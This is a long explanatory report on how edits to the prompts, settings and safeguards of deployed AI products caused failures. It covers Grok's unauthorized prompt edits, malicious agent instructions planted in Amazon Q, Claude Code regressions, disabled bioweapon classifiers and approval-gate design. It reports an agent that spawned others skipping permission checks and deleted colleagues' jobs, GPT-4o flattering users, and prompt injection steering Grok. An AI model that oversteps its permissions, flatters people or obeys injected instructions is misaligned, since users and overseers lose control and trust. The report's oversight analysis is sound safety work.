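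Anthropic also said that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve responses to requests for voting advice. Repeating the test on the website could therefore give a different result even with the same weights. VOA reported that Meta had raised a similar objection to an earlier election study because the researchers had used an API instead of the public Meta AI product. Testers can avoid much of this argument by sending the same questions through both the API and the public product on the same day and publishing both sets of answers.

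### Small edits with large effects

The size of an edit says little about the size of its effect:

| Edit | Models and tasks | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About" becomes "involving" | 13 models, one topic | Most measures of variety stay close | *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* |
| Same instruction, different wording | Qwen, education scenario | States that it needs an instruction in 0% or 100% of runs | *Read and Ignore* |
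| Effort goes from low to high | Sol and Gemini, 200 physics questions | Sol gains 14.5 points, Gemini loses 7.5 | *CaveBench* |
| Temperature goes from 0 to 1 | Four open-weight models, 1,094 questions | At most 0.46 points | *Blind Men and the Elephant* |
| Temperature goes from 0.7 to 1.3 | 13 open-weight models, 50 multiple-choice questions | Six lose 17 to 38 points, seven lose at most 10 | La Rosa |

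Version control shows how much text changed. What the operator needs to know is how much more or less often some outcome, such as a wrongly refused refund, will now occur:

$$\Delta = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{new settings}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{old settings})$$

This formula doesn't include the number of changed characters, which can't reliably predict how much behaviour changes. A length limit, for example, only matters when a reply reaches it. Cutting the limit from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 changes one digit and makes no difference to an assistant whose replies take 300 tokens, but a model that reasons for 1,500 tokens before answering would return nothing. In a prompt, deleting one word can reverse a rule, while adding a paragraph about deliveries to remote islands might affect one customer in a thousand.

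An approval gate that waived testing for one-line edits would have let almost every change in the table through untested. Running the old and new settings on the same tasks is much more informative than the length of the edit. So is removing one line of a prompt at a time, as Anthropic did in April 2026. The number of tasks needed depends on how small a drop in performance the operator wants to detect.

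### Behaviour outside the benchmark and combined changes

Most of these experiments score answers as right or wrong, which covers only part of what an assistant does. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that a prompt can change which evidence a model emphasises, or how it structures a task, without raising its score. Alder Street's assistant could start talking customers out of refunds while still answering every question about the refund policy correctly. A benchmark of policy questions would miss this change, but a reviewer reading a sample of conversations might notice it.

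Settings can also interact, so two edits that are harmless separately can be harmful together. La Rosa tested truncation sampling settings, which discard the least likely tokens before the software picks one. On the fragile models, the best truncation setting brought accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

Suppose the shop runs one of these models at temperature 0.7 with truncation on. One engineer raises the temperature to 1.3, and her test shows only a small loss because truncation limits the effect. Another engineer turns truncation off while the temperature is still 0.7, and his test shows little change. If both edits go live, the replies may get much worse, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 38 points without truncation.

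The result of one combination doesn't always carry over to another model, either. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models whose weights had been heavily compressed to save memory. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, but left the smaller Qwen3-8B's at 16% to 17%.

Ten settings with two possible values each make 45 pairs of settings and 1,024 complete combinations. An operator can't test every combination in advance, but it can test the full configuration it is about to release, including any edits colleagues have made since the last test.

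## Incidents in which someone changed a prompt without authority

Three times in 2025, instructions that a company said it had not approved reached a live AI product. Two cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X. In the third, an outsider added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant. Most of what is known about how the changes got through comes from the companies, which had an interest in how the incidents were perceived.

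### Grok in February 2025

Within days of its release, Grok 3 told some users that Elon Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI first responded by adding a line to the system prompt that kept Grok off the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). xAI was therefore already using the prompt for quick fixes when another line appeared in it, telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

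eWeek reports that a user found the line by asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and telling it to print its instructions. xAI did not yet publish its prompts, but it did little to hide them, and some users were comparing the text from one day to the next. In *Grok Grok*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, points to a line that was there on February 21 but not on February 20.

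Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led engineering, confirmed that this line was real, which matters because a chatbot can invent the text it presents as its own prompt. He said that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). The employee, whom he did not name, had come from OpenAI and in his view had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

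He did not say when the edit was made. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that the publication reproduced the behaviour once and that it had stopped by the morning of Sunday, February 23. Grok 3 had been out for less than a week, so the line was in the deployed prompt for a few days at most.

It is less clear whether anyone reviewed the edit. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asks in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* whether people can change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's first explanation suggests they could. But according to eWeek, he also said code reviewers had missed the change, and The Decoder adds that it went unnoticed before a larger update. Both accounts could be true if the employee included the line in a batch of changes that colleagues only skimmed, and never raised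 it with anyone senior.

If nobody had to approve the edit, an approval gate might well have stopped it, since a second person would have had to read a line that named the company's owner. If reviewers did approve it, xAI already had some kind of gate that failed, and it would have helped more to show reviewers the prompt changes separately or to ask Grok a few questions about misinformation before each release.

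Mowshowitz doubts that the employee misunderstood the company's culture. He suspects the employee was trying to please the bosses, and he faults xAI for letting a new employee push a system prompt alone. If he is right about the motive, a second approval would have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the reviewer, unlike the users who objected, would have worked for the same bosses.

xAI traced the edit quickly, since Babuschkin could describe the employee's career almost at once. A version history would explain that, but so would a confession, and he did not say which it was. The reports of his posts mention no new controls. He said that "the system is working as it should", because users had been able to see the prompt. By then, though, Grok had already been answering under the instruction.

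### Grok in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours that day, Grok brought up the widely disputed claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a streaming service's new name or a picture of a dog.

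Before xAI confirmed that Grok's system prompt had been changed, two computer scientists quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) suspected it, because editing the prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output. A prompt change also explains the odd replies, since an instruction about one topic can affect answers on all other topics.

Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern. xAI restored the previous prompt but did not say when. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone then deleted many of them, which left outsiders with screenshots as evidence. xAI published its statement late on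 Thursday, after not answering reporters' questions for more than a day.

Platformer also observes that the replies were so irrelevant that the edit was bound to attract attention. A line that changed only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa might have stayed in the prompt for weeks. For this reason, public reports of unauthorized edits probably over-represent the clumsy ones.

xAI said that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", but not how. The editor may have written the new text directly to the live system, or used an administrator's right to merge a change without approval. The first route would call for blocking direct writes, and the second for removing the exemption. Without knowing which one the editor took, nobody outside xAI can judge whether its repairs dealt with the cause.

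Either way, an approval gate would have prevented the edit only if it covered every route to the live prompt. A gradual rollout might also have caught the problem, because off-topic replies about South Africa would have become much more common in the first small group of conversations. But an editor who could bypass review may have been able to bypass the rollout too.

The editor's identity is still unknown. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, like several other accounts, reports that an employee made the change. xAI did not explicitly say so. It promised to ensure that employees can't change the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee did it, but an outsider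 with a stolen login would also fit. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but this is not evidence, because a chatbot has no inside knowledge of who edited its prompt.

The wording of the edit is unknown too. Grok generated a purported copy for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer warns against trusting it. On May 15, a Grok answer cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this could be a side effect of the edit, which reportedly included instructions to distrust mainstream narratives. But Newsday reported that the approved prompt xAI published that Thursday also included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Without the wording of the edit, an outsider can't tell whether the edit or the approved prompt had more to do with the Holocaust answer.

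xAI's statement mentions a thorough investigation but no log. The time it gives for the edit may have come from a version history or a record of deployments, although engineers could also have worked backwards from the first strange reply. A good audit log would have identified the login and the version to restore, but only after the replies had appeared on X.

### xAI's three promises

After the May incident xAI promised review that employees could not skip, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and public prompts.

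There is almost no evidence about the review process. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which checks it had put in place since May, and xAI does not appear to have described them publicly. Two later failures had other stated causes. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 to a software update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). When Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination in August 2026, the stated cause was prompt injection, text from outsiders that a model takes as instructions (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, 2026). This record is consistent with a review process that now works, but also with unreviewed edits that nobody outside the company has noticed.

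The monitoring team was supposed to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. The July update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7, and xAI paused Grok's replies the following evening, most of a day later. That was not clearly faster than its response in May. The team may have raised the alarm early and waited for a decision, but xAI has not published a timeline that would show whether it did.

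Outsiders can check the third promise more easily. xAI had the first prompts on GitHub the day after the May incident and invited the public to comment on every change. In July, users criticised a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). Such comments arrive after a change is live, so publication helps people detect a bad prompt but doesn't prevent its deployment.

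Publishing prompts also works only if the published text matches the live one. xAI blamed the July failure partly on a line that encouraged Grok not to fear offending people. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes live. A few days later, he noted that xAI had posted more prompt changes on GitHub, so the company had not abandoned its promise.

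The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) that xAI was still regularly releasing its system prompts. The releases covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests made through its API. The institute found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

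The record for 2026 looks worse. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page from a service that tracks GitHub projects, showed that the last update was six months old. If the page is right, xAI either changed none of these prompts for six months or stopped publishing the changes. The second seems more likely because xAI had rewritten its prompts several times in the summer of 2025, but one third-party page is weak evidence.

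Even a complete set of prompts would cover only part of the serving configuration. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had trained the model further or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when asked for more openness about such mechanisms.

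### Amazon Q in July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The extension's source code is public, but only authorised accounts are supposed to change it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's automated build system held a GitHub access credential with broader rights than it should have had. An intruder used the credential to add malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

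The added material contained instructions for the coding agent that, in the judgment of the security vendor Nudge Security, could in theory have damaged users' files and cloud resources. The instructions never ran because the code around them contained a syntax error. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217*, calls the script "inert". No control had stopped the code before its release, so it was this error that protected Amazon's customers.

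Security researchers alerted AWS, which revoked the credential, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0. Users had already downloaded version 1.84.0. The bulletin does not give that version's release date, so it doesn't show how long customers were exposed.

AWS's account also changed. In its July 23 bulletin, preserved in a repost, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification and that the issue had not affected any end users. The July 25 version confirms that the malicious code was distributed with the extension. It gives the date of the update but does not list the changes, so readers need the repost to identify them.

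Requiring a second person to approve every change before release would probably have stopped this one, if the build system's credential could not bypass the requirement. The reviewer could have rejected the change without predicting how a model would behave, because a coding assistant should not contain instructions to damage a user's files. Narrower rights for the credential would have stopped the intruder a step earlier.

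Records were useful mainly for the cleanup. Engineers can use GitHub's history of changes to find and remove bad code, but AWS did not identify the intruder. It published the hash of version 1.84.0 so that customers could recognise the bad file. Checking the hash on the day of release would not have revealed the problem, because customers downloaded exactly the file Amazon had released.

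## Incidents in which approved or unnoticed settings did harm

In the Grok and Amazon Q cases, someone inserted text that the company says it never approved. A company can also make its product worse through changes it reviewed, tested and intended, or through a setting that was wrong from the start and that nobody checked again. The two best documented examples both come from Anthropic and involve its coding agent, Claude Code, and the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons.

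### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed, and developers who called the models through the API saw no difference.

The first change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the reason for the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained, so the company added a notice at start-up and a visible effort selector, but most people did not change the setting. Anthropic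 restored the high default on April 7.

A second approver would probably not have stopped this change. The people who made it knew that quality would fall a little, but they misjudged how much users would mind. Trying medium effort on a small share of users first might have revealed this, since the complaints came quickly. The option to switch back protected few people because few used it.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to save users money. Claude Code normally sends the model the earlier conversation at every turn, including the model's reasoning, and the servers cache that text to make the next turn cheaper. The cached copy expires after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) repeats an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of conversation who pauses for an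 hour can use much of their allowance on the next message. Anthropic therefore decided to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour.

Because of a bug, the software cleared the model's old reasoning at every turn after a long break, instead of only at the first. Suppose a user takes a long break after turn 10 and then works on to turn 30. The software should have cleared the old reasoning at turn 11 and kept everything after that, leaving the model with about twenty turns of reasoning at turn 30. Instead, the model had only the latest block. It could still read the edits it had made, but not its reasons for making them. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tool. The change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper, but the shortened requests missed the cache and made those sessions more expensive. Anthropic believes these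 cache misses are why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

Several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the product displays reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

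The third change was to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added an instruction in Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction went live with Opus 4.7 on April 16, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

### How the prompt line passed weeks of tests

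Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ calls this a 3% drop in quality, which slightly overstates a result from one evaluation. Anthropic accepts that the line, together with other prompt changes, hurt coding.

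A drop of that size is easy to miss even in a suitable test. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, chance alone makes the difference between two independent runs vary with a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two prompts each pass about 70% of a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a real drop of 3 points. With 2,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the same drop is about twice the standard error. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the error further, because a task that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other.

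A limit on what the model writes between tool calls should matter most in long jobs where it has to keep track of a plan, so a suite of short exercises could show no loss however many exercises it contained.

The problem may not have ended on April 20. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the line. The phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", isn't part of that line, so it may well be a different instruction. A public version history of the prompt would have shown which instructions remained.

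### Why the causes were hard to separate

The three changes were live at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10 to 15 | No | No | No |
| April 16 to 19 | No | No | Yes |

The lower effort setting and the caching bug were the only changes that overlapped, for twelve days. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, people with long-running sessions still had the caching bug, so their complaints could easily have made it look as if effort had never been the cause. The prompt line was added on the same day that a new model was released, which made the model another possible cause.

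The changes also affected different people. Lower effort affected those who kept the default, and the caching bug affected those who returned to old sessions. In an average over all users, a severe problem in a small group looks like a mild problem everywhere. If fault k affects a share s_k of sessions and raises their complaint rate by d_k, and few sessions have more than one fault, the overall rate rises by about

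$$\Delta = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \cdots$$

Anthropic found the early reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. As a hypothetical example, if the caching bug had affected 5% of sessions and raised their complaint rate from 2% to 6%, the overall rate would have risen only to 2.2%.

An audit log would have listed all three changes with their dates, and Anthropic's version history presumably did. Finding the cause required a different kind of record. If each request log includes the effort level, software version, prompt version and time since the user's last message, an engineer can sort complaints by any of them. In the invented example, sorting by idle time would reveal the 6% immediately.

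According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, who was outside Anthropic, analysed session files from 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she described match those in Anthropic's report, though the report does not confirm everything she claimed. Her files were good evidence of a decline, but they could not show which of Anthropic's changes caused it.

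### Anthropic's new controls for Claude Code

Anthropic announced these measures:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It has added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the coding agent, that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model.
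- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a wider set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, meaning a stretch of time under observation before the change goes further.
- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the related code. In a retrospective test with that context, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

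The first measure would very likely have stopped the length limits, since Anthropic found the problem by running a broader suite. The third would have limited the damage, because Anthropic wrote the limits to address Opus 4.7's verbosity but they also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. However, the third measure is a sentence in an instruction file, which can't block a change. A check in the release system could reject any prompt change that doesn't name the model it is meant for.

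The caching bug would have been harder to catch. A gradual rollout would have helped only if someone was comparing resumed sessions with others, and a soak period only if it was long enough for people to leave sessions idle and return to them. A test that pauses a session, resumes it and checks several later turns would have taken little effort to run, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

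Of the measures, only the gradual rollout would clearly have stopped the change in default effort. Anthropic opened an account on X to explain product decisions in more depth. It did not promise to announce each prompt change, which a commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers its models pose, disclosed a failure that no user could have noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the fullest account.

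Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and judge the answers. In May 2025 it released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. About 50,000 people had access in that time and exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models. Most could talk freely rather than only rate fixed answers. The vendors vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many had no screening that would have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

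The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the duration and scale are as troubling as the mistake itself.

Approval gates and version histories deal with changes, and here there may have been none. The classifiers were off for this traffic from their first day, so a comparison of the December and June settings would have shown no difference. Finding the error would have required a list of every route by which people reach the models and the safeguards that should apply to each. Anthropic missed an opportunity of that kind in February 2026, when its first risk report did not count the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

 

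A non-binding plan from October 2024, still on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy web page (Anthropic, 2026), was stricter about exemptions. Under that plan, Anthropic would vet a partner closely before relaxing safeguards for it, to make up for the weaker protection. The contractors got the weaker protection without that vetting.

The missing log made the error last longer. Suppose Alder Street's engineers want a flag that lets them test the assistant without being blocked. Their code could skip the classifier whenever the flag is on, or it could run the classifier on every message, log the score, and check the flag only when deciding whether to block. Both designs would let testers through, but with the second an engineer could see that messages scoring 0.95 were reaching the model. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, makes the same argument for keeping blocking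 and logging on separate switches.

Even the silence could have served as a warning. Anthropic's later review found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, or about 25 a week. If flags arrive independently at an average of λ a week, the chance of a week with none is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda}$$

For λ = 25, the chance of seeing no flags is about one in 70 billion. The real classifiers would have flagged a different number, and the true chance is higher because flags come in bursts. Still, anyone counting flags from the contractor platforms separately from the rest of Anthropic's traffic should have investigated after several weeks without a flag.

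The blog post also recommends regularly sending a message that the classifier should catch and treating a miss as a failure. The test message has to take the same route as the real traffic. If it had been sent through the public API, it would have reached a working classifier, and the test would have passed without revealing the problem.

### What the later review could establish

The flag had not stopped Anthropic from keeping the conversations, so the company could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message users sent in the affected period and mark harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts marked as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

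Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of the report by ai.rud.is, explains that length matters because serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

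This is fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence about a single careful person. If Sonnet 5 failed to flag a harmful conversation, nobody read it. The red-teaming transcripts are a more specific weakness, because an attacker's requests would have looked like everyone else's. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Although 30 random transcripts showed no problems, up to about one in ten of the 378 could still be a problem.

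Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar gaps that it doesn't know about, and it has raised its rating of the biological risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Another safeguard described in the same report, a set of filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data, was misconfigured for several generations of models before Anthropic noticed the problem while investigating a new model's odd behaviour.

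### Agents under old permission instructions

The August report also describes a failure of tool permissions. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, the company did not log this employee's AI use or monitor it automatically. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start further agents with a setting that skips permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs.

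Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. A complete request log would not have prevented the deletion, but it would probably have shown whether the agent confused its jobs with other people's or ignored the difference. To prevent the deletion, the runtime would have had to reject the setting regardless of the instructions. Anthropic thinks the blocking controls it now has would very likely have done so.

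Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines, although Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work. Where monitoring exists, it often covers only a sample, and for some internal traffic the rate is 0.2%. If the system samples each request independently at that rate, it has an 82% chance of missing every request from an agent that makes 100. Sampling is reasonable for finding frequent problems, but an investigator who wants to know why one agent deleted something needs the full log.

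### Three cases from 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that made the model too flattering. By OpenAI's later account, its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the people in charge gave more weight to the good results. Late on April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, but this only softened the flattery, which came from the model's trained weights. The next day it began restoring the previous model.

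Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from instructions that xAI had already retired. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot brought the old instructions back into use, and that the update was active for 16 hours. The instructions included telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI identified the responsible lines afterwards by experimenting with the prompt. A reviewer who saw only the code change might not have realised which instructions it would add. Comparing the complete assembled prompt before and after the update would have shown the old lines.

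In September 2025, Anthropic reported three faults in how it served its models. From August 5, its routers sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault came from a change to the code that selects tokens, which exposed an old compiler bug.

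The symptoms differed between models and platforms, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later, the people investigating Claude Code faced much the same confusion. The new faults were in the product's own settings and code, and the systems that serve the models were working properly.

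### Which failures become public

Companies choose which of these incidents to publish. Anthropic explained the Claude Code changes after weeks of public complaints, when staying silent would have harmed it. It was much freer to stay silent about the classifier flag, because outsiders could not have discovered the gap. Mowshowitz credits the company for revealing things it did not have to, but adds that his fairly favourable view depends on the published failures being representative of the rest.

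The incidents below may not be representative. The Next Web reports that Anthropic redacted one incident completely. Anthropic had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the draft and published the review. It described the redacted incident as one of the most informative about the model's alignment and suggested that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. The Next Web also notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Seven of the nine rows below concern Anthropic, probably more because of how much it publishes than how often it makes mistakes.

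| Setting | Approval | How the company found the problem | Days live | What a log would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: default effort | Approved after tests | User complaints | 34 | The change, its date and the effort used for each request |
| Claude Code: clearing of old reasoning | Passed code reviews and tests | User complaints, then more than a week of investigation | 15 | Reasoning missing at every turn after a long pause |
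| Claude Code: length limits in the prompt | Approved after weeks of tests | Broader evaluations during the investigation | 4 | The exact line added, but not its effect on coding |
| Anthropic: flag that turned off classifiers | Meant for internal use only | Discovered in April 2026; the accounts cited here do not explain how | About 330 | Where the flag was on; the classifier log was off too |
| Anthropic: old permission instructions for agents | Nobody had revisited them | An agent deleted other jobs | Unknown | What the agent was trying to do |
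| OpenAI: GPT-4o update (weights) | Approved despite some testers' doubts | User complaints and its own monitoring | About 4 | Which model version answered, but not that it flattered users |
| xAI: retired Grok instructions | Arrived with a software update | Offensive public posts | Under 1 | The old lines in the assembled prompt |
| Anthropic: routing of Sonnet 4 requests | Side effect of engineering changes | User complaints | 30 until the first fix | Which type of server answered each request |
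| Anthropic: misconfigured token generation | Went out as a routine deployment | User complaints | 8 | The new setting and the time it went live |

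## Version control and approval gates, step by step

Some of these failures passed review, and others were never reviewed. Whether a gate helps depends on what it checks, which version the approval covers and which routes to the live servers it controls. At Alder Street Appliances, the invented shop from earlier, version 41 of the configuration record lets the assistant refund up to £50 without staff approval, and the returns manager wants to raise that to £60.

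### From version 41 to version 42

An engineer drafts version 42 in the shop's repository, which doesn't let anyone overwrite a released version. She means to enter 60 but types 600. She also adds a sentence to the system prompt. The review page puts the two versions side by side:

| Setting | Version 41 | Draft of version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without staff approval | Up to £50 | Up to £600 |
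| System prompt | Ends "Do not invent policy details." | Adds "You can refund up to £60 yourself." |
| Everything else | | No change |

The mismatch between £600 and £60 is easy to see here, but it would be much harder to see if one team kept the limit in a database and another kept the prompt in a file. A good comparison splits prompts by sentence and writes out every default value. It also shows the complete prompt that the model will receive, because a code update can bring in old instructions, as happened to Grok in July 2025.

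Software then assigns the draft a risk class based on which settings changed. A higher refund limit lets the assistant do more without a person involved, so this draft gets the highest class. A validator then rejects the draft because its refund limit exceeds the shop's £100 cap. The engineer corrects the limit, and the test suite runs versions 41 and 42 on the same customer questions.

The finance manager approves the corrected draft, and the gate signs it. The router sends 5% of conversations to version 42 for a waiting period, then all of them. If something goes wrong, the shop switches back to version 41. Software can enforce part of each step, and the rest is policy:

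| Step | Enforced by software | Only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed edit | Nobody can write to a released version | Giving a true and useful reason |
| Readable difference | The approver's page shows every changed value | Reading it |
| Risk class | The changed settings fix a minimum class | Raising the class if an edit looks worse than that |
| Automatic tests | A failed test blocks the release | Testing the behaviour that matters |
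| Approval | The approver's account isn't the author's | Independent judgement |
| Signing | Servers accept only the gate's signature | Deciding who may manage the key |
| Small release | The router limits the share of traffic | Choosing measures that would reveal harm |
| Waiting period | The share can't grow before a set time and number of conversations | Following up odd results that set off no alarm |
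| Full release | Only the signed version can go out | Telling the staff it affects |
| Rollback | One command, or an alarm, restores version 41 | Practising it |

How long to wait depends on traffic. If Alder Street has 2,000 conversations a day, a 5% share gives the new version 100. To have an 80% chance of noticing that complaints have doubled from 2% to 4%, the shop needs about 770 conversations on the new version, which takes eight days. After one day, if the rate had doubled, it would be comparing about four complaints with an expected two.

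The shop also has to choose who gets the new version first. Cloudflare starts with non-paying customers for one of its systems. This limits the commercial damage, but these customers may use a product differently, so a random sample makes a fairer comparison. AWS recommends an automated rollback procedure that operators test regularly and that finishes within minutes of the decision to roll back.

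### One hash for the whole record

If the finance manager approves version 42 on Monday and it goes live on Tuesday, the servers should run exactly what she read. An approval attached to a file name or a ticket doesn't guarantee that, because someone could change the file overnight. The gate should therefore compute a hash of the record and store her approval with the hash. If setting i has the name n_i and the value v_i, and H is the hash function, the record's hash can be

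$$h = H\big(n_1, H(v_1),\; n_2, H(v_2),\; \ldots,\; n_k, H(v_k)\big)$$

The software sorts the setting names before hashing, so the same settings always give the same hash. Changing any value changes the hash, and the old approval no longer applies.

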